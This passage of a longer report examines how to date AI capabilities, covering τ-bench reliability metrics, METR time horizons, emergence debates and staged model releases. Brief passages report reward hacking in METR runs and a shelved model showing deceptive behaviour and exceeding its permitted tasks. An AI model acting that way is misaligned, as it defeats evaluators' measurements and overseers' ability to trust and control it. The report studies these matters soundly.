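Agents, systems that make many tool calls in a row toward a goal, became ordinary products at about the same time. Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, as a preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT in July. *SlackBench* (2026) lists two later releases, Grok Build (May 2026) and Muse Wonder (October 2026), a model for "personal & professional AI agents".

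### τ-bench: whether the calls work every time

Most of the studies above count how often a system succeeds on one attempt, or on the best of several. Someone who lets a system change bookings or issue refunds needs to know whether it succeeds every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *τ-bench*. They worked at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and Shunyu Yao had led the work on ReAct.

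The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each, the system being tested has a written policy it must follow and tools for reading and changing a database. Another language model plays the customer from a script hidden from the system, which can learn what the customer wants only by asking.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order for cheaper versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The right outcome is to return only the bottle and mention both $54.04 and $41.64 in the conversation.

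Scoring is automatic, with no partial credit. A system passes if the final database exactly matches the single correct one and its messages contain the required information. To make sure each script led to only one correct outcome, the researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never completed.

Programmers often report a figure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks where someone can test the results and throw away the failures. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a system attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

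pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The researchers then average over all tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, for instance, pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%, while pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the eight attempts include at least one success.

GPT-4o with function calling was the best system in June 2024, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Claude 3 Opus scored 44.2% and 34.7%, and GPT-3.5 scored 20.0% and 10.8%. In the shop, GPT-4o's pass^8, the chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts, was below 25%.

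That result is poor, but better than GPT-4o's average success rate would suggest. If the model had a 61% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. Its real pass^8 was much higher, so it must have gotten some tasks right nearly every time and others hardly ever. Whether it succeeds for a customer therefore depends much more on the kind of task than on luck.

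The researchers read 40 failures by GPT-4o in the shop. Four came from mistakes in the scripts. In about 55% of the other 36, the model gave a tool the wrong input or the customer the wrong information. In 25% it made a wrong decision, often because it overlooked a rule, and in 19% it carried out only part of a request. Removing the policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points in the shop but by 22.4 at the airline, where the rules are harder to guess.

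τ-bench has weaknesses of its own. A system can pass while breaking a rule, for example by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it. The customer is a language model that can also make mistakes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that the benchmark tests only consistency, and not what happens when a tool breaks or the wording of a request changes.

### Scores since 2024

Single-attempt scores on the shop tasks have risen steadily. Princeton's *TAU-bench Retail* list from April 2025 ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first with 72.2%. By August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first with 91.9%. The second figure is less reliable than Princeton's because AnotherWrapper collects published scores and does not run the tests.

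It does not give pass^k, but the average sets a minimum for it. If a system fails a fraction f of all attempts, it fails at least one of eight attempts on at most a fraction 8f of the tasks. A failure rate of 8.1% therefore means a pass^8 of at least about 35%, which is better than GPT-4o's in 2024. The true figure is probably well above that if the failures still cluster in the same tasks.

LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer also has tools. By the same arithmetic, the model would succeed eight times out of eight on at least 94% of the tasks. Only an extremely high threshold on this test would make tool use count as absent today.

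The answer is different on newer tests. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a method for generating harder tasks in the style of τ²-bench, and models that had nearly reached the maximum on τ²-bench scored lower on these tasks. Tasks in *E-Bench* (2026) take several MCP calls and earn no partial credit. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of them but in all three on only 58.8%. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 83.0% and 57.6%.

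The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. On the leaderboard of CAR-bench, another test of agents, GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 68% to 67% on single attempts but trails it by 53% to 58% when all three attempts must succeed. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites a larger effect from APIFlow-Bench, where scores for succeeding five times out of five ranged over 44 points, compared with only 7 for succeeding at least once.

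### Choosing among the dates

| Date | What happened | What was new | Rule that the date satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Developers train a dialogue system to make API calls | Model | First demonstration, in a specialised system |
| December 2021 | OpenAI trains GPT-3 to operate a browser | Model and harness | First demonstration with a large general model |
| May 2022 | AI21 Labs trains a model to fill in a calculator's inputs | Model | Reliability threshold, for simple arithmetic |
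| October 2022 | Researchers get PaLM to use Wikipedia from a prompt, and publish code for GPT-3 | Prompt and harness | Public availability, for programmers |
| February 2023 | Microsoft puts a chatbot into Bing | Product | Default behaviour, for web search |
| March to June 2023 | OpenAI releases plugins and function calling | Tools and request format | Public availability |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 with tools | Model | Default behaviour during long reasoning, for paying users |
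| 2025 | Companies sell agents that make many calls | Harness and model | Public availability of long tasks |
| 2026 | A model passes 90% of the τ-bench shop tasks | Model | Reliability threshold, on single attempts |

The dates for tool use span about six years, compared with eight for chain of thought. Without the specialised systems at the start, both spans are roughly five years. The order is less tidy for tool use than for chain of thought. Some Bing users had web search by default four months before programmers had function calling, while high reliability on a realistic set of tasks came last.

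The delays also had different causes. GPT-3 could write out its working in July 2020, but people didn't know how to ask it to. No prompt could have made AI Dungeon search the web that month, because nobody had connected it to anything. Someone first had to build a browser that takes commands, a format for requests, and software for each service to answer them.

A date for "tool use" in general is therefore less informative than a date for using a particular tool. December 2021 is the best date for when a large language model could first operate outside software, though OpenAI had to train the model to do so. In 2023, developers could readily build an assistant to handle a shop's returns, and in June 2024 outsiders could first read how often such an assistant failed. GPT-4-32k, a 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 56.5% on the shop tasks, so a model may well have been able to pass a 50% threshold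 before the benchmark existed.

Tool use can also disappear. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) tests what models do when a tool they need is missing, which happens in practice when a company retires a service. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT plugins in the spring of 2024. In August 2025, Microsoft closed the Bing search service that WebGPT relied on, so someone with a copy of WebGPT's weights could no longer run it as Nakano and colleagues did, even though the model would generate the same requests.

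## Is one success enough, and if not, how reliable must a system be?

WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model chose one. A model that issues refunds for a shop gets one attempt per customer. People say both systems "can" do their work, but the word covers very different success rates.

### What a first success proves

A recorded success proves that success is possible, or in other words that *p*, the chance of success on one attempt, is greater than zero. This is a weak claim, because anyone who keeps trying will usually get a success out of a very unreliable system. If a system makes *k* independent attempts with the same chance each time, it fails all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

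1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and a better than even chance in 69. A successful transcript looks the same whether the system needed one attempt or 500. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a program that picks at random succeeds 25% of the time.

Failures are hard to interpret too. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had models attempt small jobs from its own software projects. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took the code's maintainers less than five minutes. Models failed it in all 30 runs, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). But if the chance of success had been 1% per run, all 30 runs would still have failed about 74% of the time.

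The formula also goes wrong when applied to an average over many tasks, because a system may do some of them reliably and others hardly ever, as GPT-4o did on τ-bench. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was around 50%, so the formula predicts at least one success in six attempts about 98% of the time. But retrying could help only with the mixed third, so six attempts would produce a success on about two-thirds of the tasks.

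Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If a task's length alone determined the chance of success, all of a system's runs on a given task should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. A system with a 1% average success rate may therefore solve one task in a hundred every time and never solve the other 99, so 500 attempts at one of those 99 would waste money.

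### Who picks out the success, and at what price?

Five hundred attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one worked. If each attempt costs *c* and checking it costs *v*, the average price of a success is

(c + v) / p

At a 1% success rate, a user needs, on average, 100 attempts and 100 checks to get one good result. When METR timed people judging whether code written by AI models was acceptable, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per run and hired contractors took 8. At the maintainers' speed, 100 checks take nearly six hours.

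Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result but wrongly accepts 1% of the others. If a system with a 1% success rate made 500 attempts, the checker would accept about five correct results and five wrong ones, so a user relying on it would be misled about half the time.

OpenAI's o3 reached a high score on ARC-AGI-1 by making many attempts at each puzzle. In this test, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that a preview version of o3 had scored 75.7% when it generated six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% when it generated 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much computing. Nobody told the model which of its attempts were right, so the computing it used includes choosing among them.

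ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 per puzzle. After OpenAI published its price for a comparable model, the foundation raised its estimate to about $200, which implies more than $30,000 per puzzle for the larger run. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. In 2026, it verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle.

The price per correct answer therefore fell from about $264 to about $0.53, a factor of roughly 500, or about 50 using ARC Prize's original estimate for o3. Anyone who only asks whether a system could solve most of these puzzles can date the capability to December 2024. If the system must also be cheaper than a person, the o3 preview was too expensive on either estimate, but Gemini 3.1 Pro easily qualifies.

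### A success that nobody has to repeat

A single success counts for most in mathematics, because a theorem needs only one proof. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine much about how the prime numbers are distributed.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he said he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, rather than an ordinary paper. The next day, the developers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified that the statement and proof were correct.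 Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in it.

Their certificate covers the theorem's statement and assumptions as well as the logic of the steps. A Lean file can be free of errors and still prove the wrong thing if it states the theorem in an easier form or assumes the result. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis and found that they matched. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several checking programs accepted the proof, and they are unlikely to share a bug because different people wrote them in different languages. One took about 28 minutes and another about three, according to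 HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

The confirmed result extends to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not to the wider generalisations that mathematicians have proposed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and that its president told the BBC the rules come from "a pre-AI era". The mathematician James Maynard said that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

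This is about as good as a first success gets for dating a capability. The check takes little effort and almost never accepts a wrong answer, so the number of failed attempts beforehand hardly matters. It is less clear whose capability the success shows. By Alpöge's account, he and Claude worked together for about six weeks, he chose the directions, and Claude far outpaced him near the end. The date is therefore for an expert working with Claude, and the date for Claude alone may be later. We also can't tell from one proof how often the pair would succeed on other unsolved problems. Alpöge was using an internal version of Claude, which raises the separate question of whether a capability counts before the public has it.

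### METR's time horizon

Most work, unlike proving a theorem, has to be done right again and again, so people usually date the capability for such work by a reliability threshold. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the system.

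Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work. They paid professionals to attempt most of them and took an average of the successful times. They then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. A system usually does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so they fitted a curve to its results:

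p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* come from the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is exactly 50%, so *h* is the system's 50% horizon. The slope, *β*, measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate *q*. With natural logarithms, solving for *t* yields

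t = h · ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

At 80% reliability, the fraction in the bracket is a quarter, so with a slope of 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be much larger. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original set of tasks, the longest recorded until then. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures imply a slope of about 0.58, from which the rest of the curve relating success rate to task length can be calculated.

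| Required success rate | Length of task for Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 7 minutes | implied by the curve |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | implied by the curve |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | implied by the curve |

The last three rows are calculated, not measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and any broken tasks could distort the result. If the scoring program rejects correct answers on one task in fifty, no system can reach 99%. But the table does show that "Claude Opus 4.5 can do five-hour tasks" means little without a success rate.

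### When could AI do one-hour tasks?

Suppose we want to date when AI could first do software tasks that take a person an hour. In January, METR (2026) published a table based on a revised set of tasks. The first model in it to reach 60 minutes at a 50% success rate is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scored exactly 60.

On METR's figures of February 2026, the first model to complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time was Claude Opus 4.6, released that month with an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. This came almost twelve months after a model first reached one hour at 50%. METR put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14 and a half hours.

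Both dates are uncertain. On the original set of tasks, METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 56 minutes instead of 60, so by that measure the first model past an hour was OpenAI's o3, at 94 minutes, in April 2025. METR's estimates also have wide error margins. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new tasks runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so the true figure could easily be below an hour. Someone who wants to be fairly sure could require the whole interval to be above 60 minutes.

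| Rule for "can do one-hour tasks" | First model in METR's tables | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, new tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |
| 50%, original tasks | o3 | April 2025 |
| 50%, new tasks, whole interval above an hour | o3 | April 2025 |
| 50%, original tasks, whole interval above an hour | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| 80%, new tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |

For the new set, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes and GPT-5's from 138 to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the original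 tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, though some of that difference is noise.

The date also depends on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 12 hours. In a research note that month, METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to the method lower recent 50% horizons and often raise 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 cleared the threshold at 80% reliability by only three minutes, so a different fit could easily show that a model from a month or two earlier had already cleared it.

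A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* found the widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons strange, since the two had previously risen together. Another suggested that noise was inflating the recent 50% figures, and said that some METR staff thought so too. If they are right, the date set by the 80% threshold deserves more trust than the one set by the 50% threshold, even though 80% is harder to meet.

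Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on this scale are equal increases in difficulty. They let the fitted curve bend instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in this flat stretch, where a small change in success rate shifts the horizon a lot.

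A model can sometimes cheat by passing a task's automatic scoring without doing the work, for instance by finding a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords as well as by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before anyone rescores them. In June 2026, it gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on how it scored the cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust. The model's behaviour was the same in all three, and the values differed because of choices about what counts as success, such as whether a run that passes by trickery is a success, a failure or no real attempt.

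METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so it can no longer say precisely when the best models reach a new task length.

### Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make them seem to?

METR scores each run as either a success or a failure, and this affects its results even when nobody cheats. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose to nearly two hours. They kept the stricter rule because averaging a score of one-half on most tasks is far easier for a system than matching human performance half the time.

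A wider dispute about such scoring began in 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but scores rose sharply above a certain size.

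In reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose larger models get each digit of a sum right gradually more often, but the examiner gives credit only if all five digits are right. The chances for the digits then multiply, as they do for the steps in a chain of thought.

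| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that a five-digit answer is entirely right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The left column rises evenly until near the end, while the right column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes this look even more abrupt, because a model with a 0.03% chance of answering each question correctly will almost certainly score zero out of 200, and improving to 1% may add only two correct answers.

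"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the way answers are scored. When GPT-3's family of models was scored on how many digits it got right in multiplication and addition, the sharp jump became a smooth rise. Under the original strict scoring, but with many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The paper also produced apparent jumps on purpose in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable metric.

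Wei answered in a blog post that the strict metric is often the one we care about. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them even though it is close. This is a good defence of using strict scoring to date a capability. But it does not support the claim that the jump was unpredictable, because anyone who had tracked accuracy on individual digits could have predicted it. Wei, Tay and colleagues had noted in 2022 that strict scoring might make gradual improvement look like emergence.

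Other evidence suggests that the choice of metric does not explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models performed at chance level until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain value, and then improved. The pattern remained when they used continuous metrics. Chain-of-thought prompting is also hard for Schaeffer and colleagues to explain, because it often hurt small models and helped very large ones. Changing the metric can change the size of an effect, but it should not turn harm into benefit.

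Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about much of the arithmetic and many of the reported cases, but they have not shown that no ability ever arrives abruptly. Their useful point for dating capabilities is that a strict rule produces a late date with little warning, while a measure of partial success shows how close the models were beforehand.

### Should the cost of an error set the threshold?

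The 50% and 80% thresholds are so far only conventions. METR has a practical reason to use 50%, since success rates near 50% are easier to measure than rates near 100%. But ease of measurement doesn't justify saying that a system "can" do a task it fails half the time.

One proposal sets the threshold by how serious a mistake would be. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* argued that a user needs a higher success rate when failure has serious consequences, when success is hard to verify, and when each attempt is expensive, as when an AI moves a large ship. In software, backups and tests make mistakes fairly easy to find and undo, but mistakes in a military operation may be irreversible.

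We can turn this into a formula. Let *V* be the value of a correct result, *L* the loss from a wrong one and *c* the cost of an attempt. Using the system pays if p · V is greater than (1 − p) · L + c, which means

p > (L + c) / (L + V)

If attempts use almost no resources, a system must succeed 50% of the time to break even when a failure loses as much as a success gains. The required rate rises to 80% when the loss is four times the gain, and to 99% when it is 99 times the gain. METR's 50% threshold therefore suits work in which a mistake loses about as much as a success gains, and its 80% threshold suits work in which a mistake loses four times as much.

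The rule changes if the user checks every result and throws away the bad ones. The loss then disappears, but the cost of checking, *v*, takes its place, and the condition becomes

p > (c + v) / V

Kwa and colleagues provide rough figures for this case. Most of the successful runs in their study cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. If an attempt costs a tenth as much as the human's work and a maintainer needs 3.5 minutes to check the result, a success rate of about 16% is enough to make delegating worthwhile for a job that would take the maintainer an hour, but a five-minute job requires 80%. If checking takes eight minutes, the five-minute job isn't worth delegating even to a system that always succeeds, because the maintainer could have finished it sooner.

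The Riemann Hypothesis fits the same rule. A proof was very valuable, and Lean's checkers could reject a bad one in minutes, so even a tiny chance of success would have justified very many attempts. Refunds are different because the wrong amount may reach the customer before anyone notices, and a shop gains little from each refund it handles correctly.

This is the best argument I can find that a threshold is more than a convention, but it works better for deciding whether to use a system than for dating when the system gained a capability. The threshold depends on prices, so a model could count as gaining a capability overnight because wages had risen, without any change in its weights or success rate. The capability would also arrive on different dates for different users.

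A single success rate can mislead even one user. GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon. Someone who can recognise those tasks in advance can rely on it fully for them, while someone who can't will see it fail about half the time, even though an error is equally serious for both.

People also fail at these tasks. Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 attempts by the professionals they hired for the longer tasks, of which 286, or about 51%, succeeded. This figure is not entirely fair to the professionals, because METR encouraged them to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and some gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability. But if a model must succeed 80% of the time to count as able to do a task, many of these professionals would not count as able to do it either.

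## Does a capability count before the public can use it?

Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis with a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. Other mathematicians could check the proof, but they could not give the model their own problems. Under the public availability rule, AI still lacked this ability on the day it helped prove the hypothesis, which sounds wrong. But it also sounds a little wrong to credit "AI" with an ability that one company has and nobody else can try.

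### From the laboratory to the ordinary user

Public availability is too coarse a rule for cases like this, because "the public" gets a capability in stages.

| Stage | Who can use the capability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | The company's own staff | The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts |
| Selected partners | People or organisations the developer picks | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in its first two weeks |
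| Paid access | Anyone who pays | Gemini 4 Carbon since 10 November 2026 |
| Free access | Anyone with an account, perhaps with limits | The "Think" button in ChatGPT |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download and run the model | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot |
| Default behaviour | Users who ask for nothing special | Long reasoning in ChatGPT from August 2025 |

Capabilities do not always go through the stages of release in the same order. OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users long reasoning in September 2024, with the preview of o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, on 20 January 2025, eleven days before OpenAI let free users try one of its own reasoning models. ChatGPT began switching to long reasoning automatically in August 2025.

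Releasing a model also does not necessarily give the public everything it can do. Google reported that Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in real software. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) notes that Google ran such tests without the model's usual safeguards, whereas subscribers get the model with them. The public therefore may not have had the capability that score measures when Carbon went on sale.

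A released model may be weaker than the version publicized earlier. The o3 that OpenAI released did worse on the ARC-AGI puzzles than the December 2024 preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

### Potential or deployment?

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), makes the best-known argument for ignoring release dates. It reviews nine definitions of artificial general intelligence and draws six principles from them. Under the fourth, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", demonstrating that a system can perform the required tasks at the required level should be enough to call it an AGI, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

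Morris and colleagues would ask whether a system can substitute for human labour, rather than how much labour it has replaced. They had in mind definitions such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A test based on economic value seems to require deployment, because a system produces economic value only when people use it. But a company may hold back a capable system for legal, ethical or social reasons, and those reasons are not facts about what the system can do.

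Gemini 4 Carbon shows the appeal of this view. On 10 November, Google widened access to the model, which it had already announced, rather than announcing a more capable one. If Carbon's capabilities count as arriving that day, they arrived because Google changed who could use it.

The opposing view is that a capability matters because of its effects, and a model that nobody outside the company can use affects nobody outside it. A softer version treats developing a capability and making it widely available as different kinds of progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mostly uses "progress" for measurable advances in AI, but distinguishes this from research and technological progress, in which theoretical breakthroughs turn into "widely available, impactful technologies". The second kind can lag far behind the first.

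Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in September 2026 that people were barely using the abilities of models already on sale, and often did not understand them well. He did not know that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, could operate the 3D modelling program Blender until it did so while making a trailer for his book. If a capability counts only once it has effects, even the date of its public release may be too early.

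Morris and colleagues seem right about what a capability is, but their principle relies on "demonstrating" it, and before release the developer usually chooses who sees the demonstration. Their own ratings reflect this problem. They wrote that no *public* system had reached the level they call "Competent AGI", since public systems were the ones outsiders could examine.

Mathematics is an exception because outsiders can confirm a success without using the model. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists spent about two weeks checking that the computer-verified proof matched the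 problem. They accepted it on 10 November without claiming to understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not yet shared.

But they can't confirm how often the model fails. The 722 manuscripts OpenAI published on 6 October came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They fall into 372 families of related results. The model solved about 9% of the problems if each family stands for one solved problem, and about 18% if each manuscript does. Andrew Sutherland, one of the mathematicians who checked Alpöge's proof, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Three of the papers were taken down within two days because of a significant error.

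### How long the gaps have been

| Capability or model | Developer announces it | Paying public gets it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal olympiad mathematics | July 2025 | November 2025, from another developer | About four months |
| Ten long-open mathematics problems (internal version of GPT-6 Astra) | 1 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | About a month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, for selected partners | No clear date | Unclear |
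| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, shelved in September | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | At least seven weeks |
| The model behind the 722 manuscripts | 8 September 2026 | Not by 29 November 2026 | Nearly twelve weeks so far |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 13 days |

In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder reports that it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without the internet or other tools, and that three former olympiad winners graded its proofs. The clearest public counterpart is DeepSeekMath-V2, whose weights DeepSeek published in late November. DeepSeek says it solved five of the six problems, as OpenAI's model had, but the problems and their solutions had been online for four months, which makes this a less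 clean test. Two researchers had also gotten five correct solutions from a public Google model within days of the competition, using a more elaborate procedure. The gap between the first demonstration and public availability therefore depends on how much help a model is allowed.

Early in 2026, the physicist Andrew Strominger of Harvard and his colleagues had a very complicated formula that they could not simplify. It described a certain interaction between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that GPT-5.2 pro, which subscribers could use, proposed the simple answer. An in-house OpenAI model that Strominger called "Super Chat" then proved it after running for 12 hours. The public model had therefore done an important part of the work, but the article does not say whether it could have done the rest. Because "Super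 Chat" is a nickname and not a product, outsiders can't easily tell which later release, if any, matches it.

The ten mathematics results are a simpler case. OpenAI had used an internal version of Astra to work on problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted the announcement on 1 August. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) described Astra as newly released on 8 September.

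Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a limited set of organisations, mainly so they could find and fix security holes. It has since released other models to the public. Mollick was using Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that Anthropic rolled out Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the day Carbon became available. It is unclear from the names when the public could first do what Mythos Preview did, particularly in security work, where safeguards may block requests that the model could fulfil.

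OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 and never released it. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The next Astra, GPT-6.2, reached paying ChatGPT users and programmers on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). GPT-6.2 is a different model, so its release does not show when the public got everything GPT-6.1 Astra could do.

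Someone who hires an assistant wants it to stay within its instructions and report honestly on its work. A model that does neither is arguably worse at the job, so a developer that withholds it for those reasons does so partly because it lacks capability. This is a problem for Morris and colleagues, who treat safety concerns as a non-technical hurdle, separate from what a system can do.

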